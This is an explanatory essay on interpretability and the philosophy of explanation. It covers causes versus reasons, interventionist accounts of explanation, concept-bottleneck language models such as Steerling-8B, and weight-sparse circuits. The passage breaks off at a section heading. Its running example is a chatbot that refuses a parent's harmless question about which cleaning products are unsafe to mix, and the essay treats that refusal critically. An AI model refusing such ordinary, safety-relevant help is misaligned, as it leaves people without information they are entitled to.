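# What a transparent causal pathway does and does not reveal about an AI system's reasons

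## Causes, reasons and the question at issue

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to make the behaviour of trained models understandable to people. Most interpretability researchers work backwards from a finished model. A smaller group builds models in which anyone can read off exactly how much each labelled internal part contributed to each output. This raises the question of whether a person who has read all those contributions knows *why* the model produced the output. The question belongs partly to engineering and partly to the philosophy of explanation and of action, where people argued about causes and reasons long before language models existed.

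### A refusal and its breakdown

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot which cleaning products should never be mixed, and the chatbot declines to help. A panel next to the reply breaks down the 9.0 score of "Sorry", the refusal's first word and the highest-scoring candidate. A unit labeled "poisoning" contributed 4.2, one labeled "household chemicals" 2.1, and one labeled "formal tone" 0.9. The remaining 1.8 came from unlabeled parts of the model. The second-highest candidate, at 7.5, was "Never", which would have begun a useful answer ("Never mix bleach with ammonia").

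The figures are fictitious, but models that allow such a panel exist. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe Steerling-8B, a language model from the company Guide Labs. According to *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026), it is the largest publicly available language model that is interpretable by design. Its predictions pass through a concept bottleneck, a layer of labelled concept variables, and the score of any candidate word y then splits into parts that add up exactly:

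ℓ(y) = φ₁(y) + φ₂(y) + … + φₙ(y) + ρ(y)

Here ℓ(y) is the score, each φ is the contribution of one concept, and ρ is the residual, the part that no concept accounts for. The labels come from a library of more than 33,000 concepts.

The parent has learned that the "poisoning" unit did more than any other item on the list to put "Sorry" in front. But the parent may well have wanted to know whether the chatbot took them for a poisoner, and whether there was any good reason to turn them away. No single line of the panel answers either question, and people disagree about whether the lines together do.

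### Three things "why" can ask for

The difference between causes and reasons is easy to miss in everyday English because people use "the reason" for all sorts of explanations. When they say the reason the road is icy is that the temperature fell overnight, they are naming a cause, not something the road took into account. Someone who asks why a person did something may want to know what produced the action, what consideration the person acted on, or what would justify it. Philosophers call the consideration an agent acted on a *motivating reason*. A *normative reason* is a consideration that counts in favour of an action, whether or not the agent acted on it.

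*Reasons for Action* (2016), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates these distinctions with a Chancellor, the British finance minister, who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a normative reason for it. But this Chancellor is corrupt, and her motivating reason is that the tax will benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company. The causes of her decision are distinct from both reasons. They are presumably her belief that the company would gain, her desire for it to gain, and the events in her brain that led to her signature. A neuroscientist could trace those events from start to finish without considering whether the tax was a good idea.

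The encyclopedia's other example, Othello, shows why it matters to separate the Chancellor's belief from the thing she believes. Othello kills Desdemona because he believes that she has been unfaithful. His belief explains the killing, but he broods over and acts on her supposed infidelity, not his own state of mind, even though the infidelity never happened. His jealousy also helps to explain the killing, but it isn't a consideration he acts on. He has no normative reason to kill her. The distinction also holds when the belief is true. In an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*, John punches Peter after finding out that Peter has betrayed him. John's knowledge explains the punch, but he punches Peter for the betrayal.

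Philosophers disagree about what a motivating reason is. An older view makes it a mental state. Most who write on the subject now take it to be a fact or a proposition, which is what the agent believes rather than the state of believing it. An investigator could in principle find a motivating reason among a model's units if such reasons are mental states. If they are facts or propositions, the units could at most contain a state that is *about* one.

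Behaviour can also have a cause without a motivating reason. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined someone with a brute disposition to turn on radios, who sees nothing good about turning them on. The disposition explains the behaviour, but the person does not seem to be acting for a reason.

The same distinctions apply to the parent's question. The panel gives contributions to the score for "Sorry", which are evidence about what caused the refusal. These contributions are consistent with several motivating reasons, such as that the parent might mean to harm someone or that a company policy rules the topic out. Perhaps the chatbot had no motivating reason, like the man with the radios. The normative reasons seem to weigh against refusing, whatever the panel contains, because a parent who knows what not to mix runs a safer household.

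Writers on AI transparency easily shift between asking about the reasons for an output and asking about its causes. Mittelstadt's *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* begins from the expectation that people affected by an important decision can understand its "rationale or reasons". On the next page, it describes a fully interpretable model as one where a human can understand the full set of causes of an output. The step from reasons to causes may be justified, but it needs an argument.

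### Units, activations and logits

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations. A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Those numbers then pass through layers of simple components called neurons. A typical neuron multiplies each number it receives by a *weight*, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The result is the neuron's *activation*. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same from one request to the next, while the activations change with each input.

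The term *unit* covers any internal part of a model that someone can set to a chosen value. A unit can be a neuron, a single weight, a labelled concept variable like "poisoning", or a direction in activation space. The activations of a thousand neurons, written as a list, give a point in a thousand-dimensional space, and a direction in that space is a fixed pattern in which many neurons rise and fall together.

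At the end of the computation, the model has a list of numbers, h, that summarises the text so far. It also has a list of weights, W(y), of the same length for every token y in its vocabulary. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products gives the *logit* of y, the raw score that the panel breaks down. To turn logits into probabilities, the model raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total, so that the probabilities add up to one. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. "Sorry" has a logit 1.5 higher than "Never", so it is about four and a half times as probable.

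### Interventions and Woodward's minimal condition

A *causal model* is a set of variables with equations that give each variable's value in terms of its direct causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* sets out the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which each equation has the form Xᵢ = F(Paᵢ, Uᵢ). Paᵢ stands for the direct causes ("parents") that the model includes, and Uᵢ stands for everything it leaves out. Each equation represents a separate mechanism that could break while the others kept working.

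An *intervention* sets a variable to a value from outside and leaves the rest of the system to run as before. Formally, it replaces the equation for X with X = x. The encyclopedia illustrates why this matters with a barometer. Low air pressure causes both a low reading and a storm, so a low reading predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down by hand doesn't affect the weather. If X is the reading and Y is the storm, then P(Y | X = x) differs from P(Y), whereas P(Y | do(X = x)) equals P(Y), where "do" is Pearl's notation for an intervention.

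A proper intervention must also take full control of X, affect Y only through X, and be independent of other causes of Y. Giving a patient a pill fails the second condition if the patient recovers because of the ritual of taking medicine rather than the drug. Moving a barometer needle fails the third if the person moving it checks the air pressure first. Medical experimenters go to great lengths to meet these conditions. Meeting them is almost easy with a neural network, because an engineer can stop the computation, overwrite one activation and let the remaining steps run. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, describe this as an advantage that researchers on neural networks have over those who study the human brain.

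Observing a model's activations does not, by itself, show whether the model uses the information they contain. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare it to throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough instruments, one might recover the word from the ripples, but this would not show that the pond uses it. Similarly, a researcher may be able to decode "this request concerns poison" from a model's activations even though that information has no influence on the reply.

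The philosopher of science James Woodward, in *Downward Causation and Levels*, defines causation itself through interventions. His minimal condition is that X causes Y in background circumstances B if some possible intervention that changes X from x₁ to x₂ would change Y from y₁ to y₂. In symbols:

in B, do(X = x₁) gives Y = y₁ and do(X = x₂) gives Y = y₂, where x₁ ≠ x₂ and y₁ ≠ y₂

A variable X that meets the condition is a *difference-maker* for Y. If chance plays a part, changing X may change the probabilities of Y's values. Woodward adds that the same setting of X must bring about the same value of Y, or the same probabilities, over some range of background circumstances. He also insists that only variables can be causes, so "The network caused the refusal" becomes a causal claim in this sense only when it names something about the network that could have been different.

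The parent's case shows how the condition works and how weak it is. Let X be the activation of the "poisoning" unit, Y the first word of the reply, and B the parent's question with the other contributions unchanged. Assume that the chatbot always prints the top-scoring word and that none of the listed units affects the score for "Never". Setting "poisoning" to zero lowers the score for "Sorry" by 4.2, to 4.8. "Never" scores 7.5, so the reply now begins with "Never", which makes the unit a difference-maker for the first word.

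It is less clear whether "formal tone" was a cause of the refusal. Setting it to zero lowers the score of "Sorry" to 8.1, which is still the highest, so the unit contributed to the score but removing it changes nothing the parent can see. But the condition requires only that *some* intervention change Y. If the unit can take negative values, and the opposite activation subtracts 0.9 instead of adding it, "Sorry" drops to 7.2 and no longer has the highest score. The answer therefore depends on which settings count as possible, and on whether Y is the word or its score. Madsen and colleagues limit the settings by allowing only interventions of a kind that training has prepared the model for, which for concept variables means staying within the range of values already observed or sampled.

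### Four answers, and what each assumes about minds

The parent can ask why the chatbot refused without holding any view on machine minds. The behaviour of any physical system has causes that can be found, and whether the refusal was good or bad does not depend on what produced it. Only a motivating reason appears to require something that can act on a consideration. There are four main positions on whether the parent could learn why the chatbot refused from a complete record of its units, and they differ over how much weight to give this apparent requirement.

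One position is that knowing what makes a difference to an outcome is the same as knowing why it happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* describes an interventionist theory on which explaining an outcome means showing how it would have changed had its causes been different. This position assumes that whether something has a mind doesn't affect what counts as an explanation, so the same standard applies to a chatbot's refusal and to the electric field around a charged wire.

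Other philosophers agree that the explanation is causal but look for the cause at a higher level than the units. In general, they hold, a cause should include neither too much nor too little detail for its effect, a requirement known as proportionality. For example, a gas's temperature explains its pressure better than a list of molecular positions does. This position assumes that any goals and beliefs the model has are higher-level states that many different arrangements of units could produce, but it does not require the model to have a mind.

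The view that descends from Donald Davidson's work on action adds the requirement that a reason have content as well as a causal role. It must be about something, as Othello's belief was about Desdemona, and it must help bring about the action. Anyone who applies this view to a chatbot assumes that at least some of its internal states can be about things and can therefore be mistaken. The view leaves open whether the chatbot is conscious.

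Interpretationists hold that having beliefs, goals and reasons is just behaving in ways that are best understood by attributing them. The evidence for the chatbot's reasons is therefore how it behaves across many requests, including ones nobody has made yet, and not how it works inside. Interpretationists assume that nobody has to settle first whether the chatbot has a mind. On their view, if attributing beliefs and reasons to it makes the best sense of its behaviour, it has them in the only sense that anything does.

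## What an architecture can guarantee about each unit

All four positions start from a complete record of the model's units, and arguing over that record is worthwhile only if it is accurate. The designers of models like Steerling-8B try to ensure accuracy by building the model so that certain facts about its units hold whatever it learns. Such a fact is an *architectural guarantee*. The parent's panel rests on one, though it covers less than a reader might expect from the panel's figures.

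### From bird classifiers to Steerling-8B

Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced concept bottleneck classifiers in 2020. Given a photograph of a bird, a concept bottleneck model first estimates concepts that people have chosen and labelled, such as wing colour and beak shape, and then predicts the species from those estimates alone. An ordinary classifier predicts the species directly from the photograph. In the simplest concept bottleneck model, the second step is a weighted sum, so anyone can see how much each concept added to the score for "blue jay". If the model gets the wing colour wrong, a person can correct that value and have the model predict again.

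Any list of concepts leaves things out, and in language it leaves out a great deal. For example, no reasonable list of topics and tones determines whether the next word is "a" or "the". In 2024 Aya Abdelsalam Ismail, a co-founder of Guide Labs, and her colleagues extended the bottleneck to generative models and added a second channel of unlabelled concepts for whatever the labelled ones miss. Steerling-8B has the same two channels. Guide Labs announced it in February in *Steerling-8B* (2026), and Madsen and colleagues published the full paper in August.

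They first had to label the training corpus. They used a language model to tag 44 million short passages, merged the tags into a library of concepts, and trained a smaller model to label the corpus's roughly 11 billion passages with those concepts. A label records only that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage, not which words express it.

Most of Steerling-8B is a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, and this "backbone" produces the summary list h. The concept module sits between h and the final step that scores each token. Two small networks read h and give every concept an activation between 0 and 1. Each concept also has an *embedding*, a list of numbers as long as h that stays the same once training ends. The module multiplies each labelled concept's embedding by its activation and adds up the results to get a list k̂. It does the same for the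 unlabelled concepts, which are three times as numerous, to get û. Whatever remains of h goes into a third list, ε:

h = k̂ + û + ε

The final step multiplies h by the token's weights W(y), so the logit splits in the same way:

ℓ(y) = k̂·W(y) + û·W(y) + ε·W(y)

Each labelled concept i adds kᵢ × (Kᵢ·W(y)) to the score of word y, where kᵢ is the concept's activation and Kᵢ its embedding. The factor in brackets is fixed after training. An active concept therefore raises and lowers the scores of the same words in every text, and only the size of the effect varies.

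The sum is exact because ε is defined as whatever the concepts leave over. If an engineer replaced every concept embedding with random numbers, ε would change to compensate and the sum would still be exact. In *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) described an earlier version without ε, in which the model had to make every prediction from k̂ and û alone. Madsen and colleagues tested that option but kept ε because removing it reduced the model's capability too much. To reduce the model's reliance on ε, they randomly deleted parts of it during training.

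### Five conditions

Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that the decomposition could be "algebraically exact but practically vacuous", so they require more than algebraic exactness. They call a model *inherently interpretable* if its training procedure produces models that meet five conditions. The definition is relative to a particular kind of explanation and family of interventions.

| Condition | What it requires | What supports it in Steerling-8B |
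|---|---|---|
| Nativeness | The variables in the explanation take part in computing the output | The position of the concept module |
| Agreement | The explanation predicts an intervention's effect before anyone intervenes | The additive arithmetic |
| Validity | Training has prepared the model for the intervention | The training procedure, and limits on how far an edit may go |
| Interpretation | Each description is true of what its variable encodes | Labelled training data |
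| Coverage | The variables account for at least a stated share of the prediction, and the explanation reports the rest | Training penalties on the use of ε |

The agreement condition has an exact form. If Δℓ(y) is the observed change in a logit after an intervention, and Δ̂ℓ(y) is the change that the explanation predicts, then

|Δℓ(y) − Δ̂ℓ(y)| ≤ ξ

where ξ is the permitted error. For edits inside an additive bottleneck, ξ is zero.

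The paper defines *causal faithfulness* as nativeness, agreement and validity, and *semantic faithfulness* as interpretation and coverage. Causal faithfulness doesn't depend on the labels. If someone renamed the "poisoning" unit "gardening", its contribution to "Sorry" would still be 4.2, and removing it would still lower the score by 4.2. A sensible label can also be incomplete if the variable carries information the label doesn't mention, a fault known as concept leakage.

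No arithmetic can guarantee the interpretation condition, so the evidence for it has to come from measurement. In one study, people rated from 1 to 5 how well various names fitted the words most characteristic of a concept. The library's own names averaged 3.98, names written by other people 3.50, and the closest wrong names 2.72. But the words came from the tagged text, so the study supports the library, not the variables that the model later learned. To test those, the researchers had a language model compare each concept's name with the tokens that its embedding raises most. The average score was 3.77 out of 5 before instruction training, the stage that teaches a model to answer requests. This is decent evidence about how a concept affects the output, but it doesn't show what makes the concept active.

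### A worked example

Suppose that two concepts contribute 1.8 and 0.9 to a token's logit and that the residual is −0.2:

1.8 + 0.9 − 0.2 = 2.5

The agreement condition requires that setting the second concept's activation to zero lower the logit from 2.5 to 1.6. The edit should also be valid, since most concepts have an activation of zero in most texts. However, the guarantee holds only if the engineer keeps the residual ε at −0.2. If the software recalculated ε as whatever the remaining concepts left over, ε would absorb the missing 0.9 and the logit would still be 2.5.

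People who use the model see words, and the choice of words depends on probabilities. Let there be one rival token, with a logit of 2.0 that the second concept does not affect. Then the first token's probability is

e^2.5 / (e^2.5 + e^2.0) ≈ 0.62

before the removal, and

e^1.6 / (e^1.6 + e^2.0) ≈ 0.40

after it. It is tempting to say that the concept contributed 0.22 to the probability, but this figure belongs as much to the rival as to the concept. If the rival's logit were 5.0, the same removal would lower the probability from 0.08 to 0.03. If the concept also added 0.9 to the rival's logit, removing it would lower both scores equally and leave the probability at 0.62.

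The effects on probability aren't additive either. Removing only the first concept lowers the probability by 0.41, and removing only the second lowers it by 0.22. Removing both lowers it by 0.52, less than the sum of 0.63, because each probability is an exponential divided by a total over the whole vocabulary, which has about 100,000 tokens in Steerling-8B.

The accounting is still exact for comparisons between two tokens, because their relative odds depend only on the difference between their logits. Removing the second concept therefore multiplies the odds of the first token over the other by e^−0.9, or about 0.41, regardless of the vocabulary's size. So to find out why the chatbot wrote "Sorry" and not "Never", the parent needs each concept's contribution to "Sorry" *minus* its contribution to "Never". A panel that lists only contributions to "Sorry" could put "household chemicals" near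 the top even if that concept contributed more to the helpful answer than to the refusal.

### What lies outside the guarantee

A corrected panel would still not explain why a question about cleaning products activated "poisoning". The activations depend on h, which comes from a backbone as opaque as that of any other language model. Two training runs could produce different backbones with the same list of concepts. Ismail and colleagues partly address this by estimating how much each word of the prompt raised a concept's activation. They move from a blank token to the actual word in small steps and add up the model's sensitivity along the way. For the parent's question, this might single out the word "mixed", but it would not show what the network did with that word.

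Madsen and colleagues describe inherent interpretability as "a targeted guarantee for specified attribution queries" and say they do not claim that the entire model is understandable. They also offer a list of training passages that resemble an output, but they present it as a similarity search, without claiming that the passages caused the output.

The guarantee also covers only one token at a time, given the text so far. Steerling-8B writes in blocks of 64 positions. In the paper's benchmark tests, it starts with a blank block, fills the position where it is most confident, and reruns the whole computation before filling the next. If an edit changes "Sorry" to "Never", every later step starts from different text, with a different h and different active concepts. Madsen and colleagues summarise a passage by adding up each concept's contributions to its tokens. This is a reasonable description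 of existing text, but it does not predict what the model would have written without the concept. The difference between the two is larger for an AI agent that works for hours, searching files and running code. The paper lists decomposing an agent's decisions among its goals for future work.

### Cost, performance and coverage

Guide Labs trained Steerling-8B on 1.2 trillion tokens, using 320 Nvidia A100 chips for about 21 days, and then on another 150 billion tokens. The concept module accounts for about 4% of the model's parameters. In experiments with smaller models, Madsen and colleagues found that adding the module had a small effect on how performance improves with computing power, and that this effect stayed the same as scale increased.

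They compared Steerling-8B with six open models of similar size, all from 2025 or earlier, each trained with two to sixteen times as much computing power. Before instruction training, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, about a tenth below the average of the others, which ranged from 48.2% to 67.3%. The instruction-following version did worse relative to its peers, averaging 33.6% on six benchmarks, while five comparable models averaged about 45% and the best reached 55.4%. These comparisons can't show how much of the gap is due to interpretability and how much to less training compute, but "competitive" is a generous description of the instruction-following version, which is the one a parent would chat with.

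For coverage, the paper reports the fraction of the logit's total magnitude that comes through the concept module:

(|k̂·W(y)| + |û·W(y)|) / (|k̂·W(y)| + |û·W(y)| + |ε·W(y)|)

In the worked example this would be 2.7 / 2.9, or 93%. Steerling-8B averaged 87.6% before instruction training and 89.3% after it. But the numerator includes û, so these figures also count concepts that had no labels in training. The share that passes through labelled concepts alone must be lower, and that is the share relevant to whether a person can read the panel.

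### Exact accounting and weak control

If the panel is accurate about what each concept contributes, editing a concept should reliably change what the model does, but it did not in the most practical test so far. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave Steerling-8B short patient cases and checked whether its replies recognised emergencies and other hazards. It caught 47 of 132 hazardous cases written by a physician and missed 85. For each case, the researchers overwrote 20 concepts whose activations best separated caught hazards from missed ones. Strangely, the best setting was zero, which switches the hazard concepts off. It corrected 17 of the misses but made the model miss 25 hazards it had previously caught. Switching off random concepts corrected 26 misses and caused 29 new ones, and the difference between the two results was not statistically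 significant.

Some of those reversals may be due to chance, because Basu and colleagues generated the original replies with random sampling and mention switching to deterministic generation only for other methods. They also describe the concept library as medical, but it is a general one and may lack a good concept for many of the hazards. Even so, the method did no better than random edits, so it did not provide control.

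None of this conflicts with the agreement condition, because overwriting a concept can shift every logit at that step by exactly the predicted amount without producing a better reply. One reason is that the module comes after the backbone, so an edit there makes certain words more or less likely without leading the backbone to process the case as an emergency. An edit can also affect word choice in unintended ways. When Madsen and colleagues subtracted the full contribution of a concept for academic and commercial publishing, unrelated tokens such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely, because the concept had been lowering their scores. They now subtract only the positive contributions.

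To influence the backbone itself, the researchers add the concept's embedding to the model's internal state in earlier layers, and the remaining layers carry it forward. But those layers do not simply add up their inputs, so the exact equation no longer predicts the result. The researchers tried this on 72 concepts and had a language model score the resulting text from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept and for quality. The steered text scored 1.07 for presence and 0.97 for quality. Naming and describing the concept in the prompt scored 0.91 and 1.59, so the concept was less present but the writing was much better. The method often failed outright with less frequent concepts, and roughly a third never became active at any strength. The researchers attribute this to the absence of such injections from the model's training. After they added some, the scores rose to 1.25 and 1.06.

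Control can also be weak because information reaches the output by another route. Suppose that a labelled concept contributes 0.1 to a logit of 2.5 and the residual contributes 2.4. The decomposition is exact, but removing the concept only lowers the logit to 2.4. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) offers some support for this explanation in image classifiers. It reports that, on photographs of birds, a design with fewer routes around the bottleneck gained more from correct edits to its concepts and lost more from incorrect ones. The paper describes this result as consistent with less bypassing, though not a direct measurement of it.

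In *The Standard Interpretable Model* (June 2026), Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues compared four small interpretable language models. They trained the four from scratch on simple stories, with 623 concepts and the same backbone, GPT-2, an OpenAI design from 2019. They also trained an ordinary model for reference. They measured *perplexity*, which is higher the worse a model predicts text, and how much intervening on a concept changed the next-token probabilities on average. In a further test, they switched groups of related concepts on and off and recorded the total probability of the words associated with each group.

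| Design | Perplexity | Average causal effect of concepts | Probability of associated words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck with no residual | More than ten times the ordinary model's | Strongest | More than doubles when the concepts go from off to on |
| Bottleneck with an unrestricted residual | Close to the ordinary model's | About a third of the strongest | Rises less |
| Steerling-style | Close to the ordinary model's | Weakest | Near zero when off, similar to the first design when on |
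| ICRM, the researchers' own design | Lowest of the four | About twice that of the unrestricted residual | More than doubles |

The first two rows show the basic trade-off. Without a residual, the concepts control the output but the model predicts text poorly. An unrestricted residual lets the model predict well, but the concepts lose most of their influence. Barbiero and colleagues illustrate this loss with a classifier that can recognise an apple from its size and roundness, which are labelled concepts, or from its texture, which is unlabelled. If texture is easier to learn from, the residual soon accounts for the right answers and the labelled part stops improving. In their own design, they train the labelled part as though the residual did not exist, and let the residual learn only what the labelled part has not captured.

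The low score for the Steerling-style model calls for more caution. Barbiero and colleagues changed concept activations directly in the other three models, but in this one they injected embeddings into early layers, so its score reflects the method of intervention as well as the design. The same model showed the sharpest contrast on the word test. The models were also very small, and the researchers were comparing a rival's design with their own. The result shows that an exact decomposition does not ensure a large causal effect, but it is not enough to rank Steerling-8B itself.

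### A guarantee about missing connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI built in a different kind of guarantee, one that involves no labels. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained transformers in which most weights are zero. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the network and set the others to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand survived. This method guarantees that each neuron has few connections, and anyone can rule out a direct influence wherever a connection is missing. It does not guarantee that the surviving neurons correspond to ideas a person would recognise.

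Gao and colleagues trained sparse models on Python code and devised 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, such as whether to end quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they froze as many parts of the model as they could at their average activations while keeping the error below a set level. The unfrozen parts form a *circuit*. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary "dense" models with a comparable prediction error on the training text. Freezing only the parts in a circuit badly damaged performance, which suggests that the model depends on them.

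The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and 9 connections. One neuron is active at any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text, uses the first neuron to locate the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the place where the quotation should close. A person can follow this computation from input to output, including the kind of processing that remains hidden in Steerling-8B's backbone.

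A circuit for closing nested lists provides better evidence of understanding. It estimates how deeply brackets are nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. This average shrinks as the text gets longer, so Gao and colleagues expected the model to make mistakes on long lists. The full network did make such mistakes, as did dense models of similar ability.

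The method's successes have been on very simple behaviour, though, and the parts of a circuit can also serve other functions. Four main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, of which the circuit uses only 9. Gao and colleagues also report that sparse models are extremely inefficient to train and run, and are still hard to keep interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

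A July 2026 study dispensed with chosen tasks and asked whether single weights make sense across all the text a model handles. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, removed one weight at a time and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then proposed short rules for those places, such as "the previous token is a quotation mark and this one is a word". To test a rule, the researchers restored the weight only where the rule applied and calculated how much of the damage this repaired:

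recovery = 1 − (E_rule − E₀) / (E_removed − E₀)

E₀ is the intact model's prediction error, E_removed is the error with the weight removed everywhere, and E_rule is the error with the weight restored where the rule applies. A rule passed if it recovered at least 75% of the damage and its opposite recovered no more than 25%. It also had to apply to no more than half of all positions, because a rule that always applies would recover all the damage without explaining anything.

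On ten fresh samples of text, 15% of the nonzero weights in Gao and colleagues' sparse model reliably passed, compared with 9.6% in a second sparse model and 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models. About a quarter of the sparse models' most influential weights passed. A rule of this kind describes when a weight matters, but not what it does then. The procedure found no reliable rule for the other 85% of nonzero weights in the best model, although anyone can look up each weight's value and the two parts it connects.

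## The case that knowing what makes a difference is knowing why

Someone who knew every weight in a network and every contribution to a reply could still wonder whether those facts explained the reply. For interventionists, facts explain an outcome if they show what it depends on, so that someone could work out what would have happened had things been different. By this standard, a model with guaranteed causal roles is unusually easy to explain, at least where the guarantees apply.

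### What-if questions

Woodward (1997), in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, develops the view from a textbook calculation. A long, straight wire carries an even positive charge. To find the electric field around it, a physicist treats the wire as a row of tiny point charges and adds up their contributions, which gives

E = λ / (2πε₀r)

where E is the strength of the field, λ the charge per unit of length, r the distance from the wire and ε₀ a constant of nature. According to an older theory, this explains the field because the result follows logically from a law. Woodward thinks that something else makes it explanatory. Anyone who has the formula can see that doubling the charge would double the field and that moving twice as far away would halve it. The same method gives the field for a wire bent into a circle or for a charged sphere. It also shows what doesn't matter, such as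 whether the wire is copper or iron. In this paper, Woodward holds that answering a range of such what-if questions is both necessary and sufficient for explaining something.

The requirement rules out some explanations that logic alone would allow. A man who takes birth control pills will not become pregnant, but the pills don't explain this, because he would not have become pregnant without them either. The requirement also rules out coincidences. Even if all the coins in someone's pocket are dimes, putting in a penny will not turn it into a dime. An explanatory generalisation has to keep holding when someone intervenes on the conditions it mentions, a property that Woodward calls *invariance*. The agreement condition for models like Steerling-8B places a very similar requirement on the equation for a word's score.

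The parent can therefore use the panel in much the same way as a physicist uses the formula for the wire. Let a be the activation of "poisoning" as a fraction of its actual value. If everything else stays the same, the score of the refusal is

ℓ("Sorry") = 4.8 + 4.2a

If none of the listed units affects "Never", as assumed earlier, its score stays at 7.5, and the chatbot refuses as long as a is greater than 2.7/4.2, or about 0.64. Weakening the unit by a quarter would not have changed the answer, but weakening it by half would have produced the helpful one. Removing "household chemicals" would also have produced the helpful answer, by lowering the refusal's score to 6.9, below 7.5.

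### What after-the-fact analysis can miss

Researchers who analyse a finished model can't promise answers like these, and they sometimes find striking patterns that turn out to make no difference. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz et al., 2026) studies small language models that reason in "latent thoughts", lists of numbers that a model feeds back into itself instead of writing out its steps. Earlier researchers had decoded the latent thoughts of one such model, Coconut, as it solved puzzles about finding a path through a network of linked concepts. They found what looked like a search, in which the first thoughts spread probability over several candidate steps and later ones concentrated it on steps that led to the target.

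Aswal and colleagues found the same pattern in a control model that had fixed, learned tokens in place of the feedback loop. They then removed Coconut's latent thoughts. On the path puzzles, where the apparent search had turned up, its accuracy barely changed, from 98.0% to 97.8%. On arithmetic problems, it fell from 35.7% to 7.7%.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, collect other failures of this kind. Saliency maps, for example, highlight the parts of an input that the output is most sensitive to, but some of these maps barely change when researchers randomise the network's parameters. An interventionist concludes that information found in a model's activations does not explain its output until an intervention shows that the output depends on it. The design of a concept bottleneck settles in advance whether the output depends on each variable in the bottleneck.

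### Prediction and repair

The interventionist view also makes sense of why people want explanations. Someone who knows what an outcome depends on can predict it in new circumstances and knows what to change to get a different one. In 2002, the biologist Yuri Lazebnik asked whether a biologist could fix a radio, and proposed the ability to fix a broken system as a test of understanding it. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) adds the requirement that the repair be minimal. Without this requirement, someone could pass the test by replacing a broken radio with a working one, without knowing how either works.

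Concept bottlenecks pass this test in simple cases, such as correcting a bird classifier's estimate of wing colour. Steerling-8B did badly on a harder version, when researchers edited its concepts to make it recognise more medical emergencies. That result doesn't count against interventionism, because the researchers did not know what the whole reply depended on. Interventionism implies that people can control a system only about as far as they know its dependencies.

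The parent may object that a list of what the refusal depends on still leaves out whether the chatbot took them for a poisoner. An interventionist will ask what the parent hopes to learn from the answer. Perhaps they want to know whether the chatbot would have helped if they had mentioned their toddler, or whether it would have refused a chemistry teacher who asked the same thing. Both questions are about what the refusal depends on, and the parent can answer them by changing the prompt and trying again. If some further fact about the chatbot's reasons would not change the answer to any such question, it is hard to see what that fact would explain.

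### Feynman and superconductivity

This argument is strong, but it relies on someone actually having the answers. Woodward's *Explanatory autonomy* (2018) distinguishes *exhibiting* an explanation from claiming, even correctly, that one exists in principle. He was replying to the philosophers Franklin-Hall and Weslake, who had argued that his theory must always favour fundamental physics. They reasoned that if explanations are better the more what-if questions they answer, explanations from physics will always be best, because in principle they answer them all.

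Woodward replies that physics answers very few of them in the relevant sense. The behaviour of the stock market may follow from the theory of elementary particles, but no economist would say that this explains a crash. He compares the difference to that between knowing that a theorem has a proof and producing the proof. His best example is Richard Feynman, who said in the mid-1950s that he did not understand why some materials become superconducting, losing all electrical resistance at low temperatures. Feynman had helped to create quantum electrodynamics, the fundamental theory of how electrons behave, and he knew that it governed the electrons in a superconductor. But he lacked an account of the factors on which superconductivity depends. John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer supplied one, and won the Nobel Prize for it.

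A person with a complete record of a network's weights is in some ways better off than Feynman, who could not calculate the behaviour of a superconductor from the fundamental equations. With the right hardware, anyone who has the weights can calculate what the network will do by running it. The run is a derivation of the output, with every step recorded. Woodward even allows that people can exhibit a derivation that no human can follow.

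But he also requires an explanation to contain enough information for someone to read off the *pattern* of dependence, and a single run of the network gives only one outcome. To find out what would have happened under other conditions, an engineer has to run it again. Even after a thousand runs, the engineer could miss the pattern, just as a physicist could measure the field strength at a thousand points around a charged wire without noticing that the field halves when the distance doubles.

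The panel shows a pattern only for the last step of the computation. That step is additive, so a person who knows what each concept contributes also knows the effect of changing any combination of concepts. The units in the backbone interact, so the effect of changing two together may not equal the sum of the effects of changing each alone. Three hundred units that can each be on or off have more combinations than there are atoms in the observable universe. An engineer can get the answer to any one what-if question about those units, but a list of what each unit does on its own provides hardly any of these answers.

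### A microprocessor with nothing hidden

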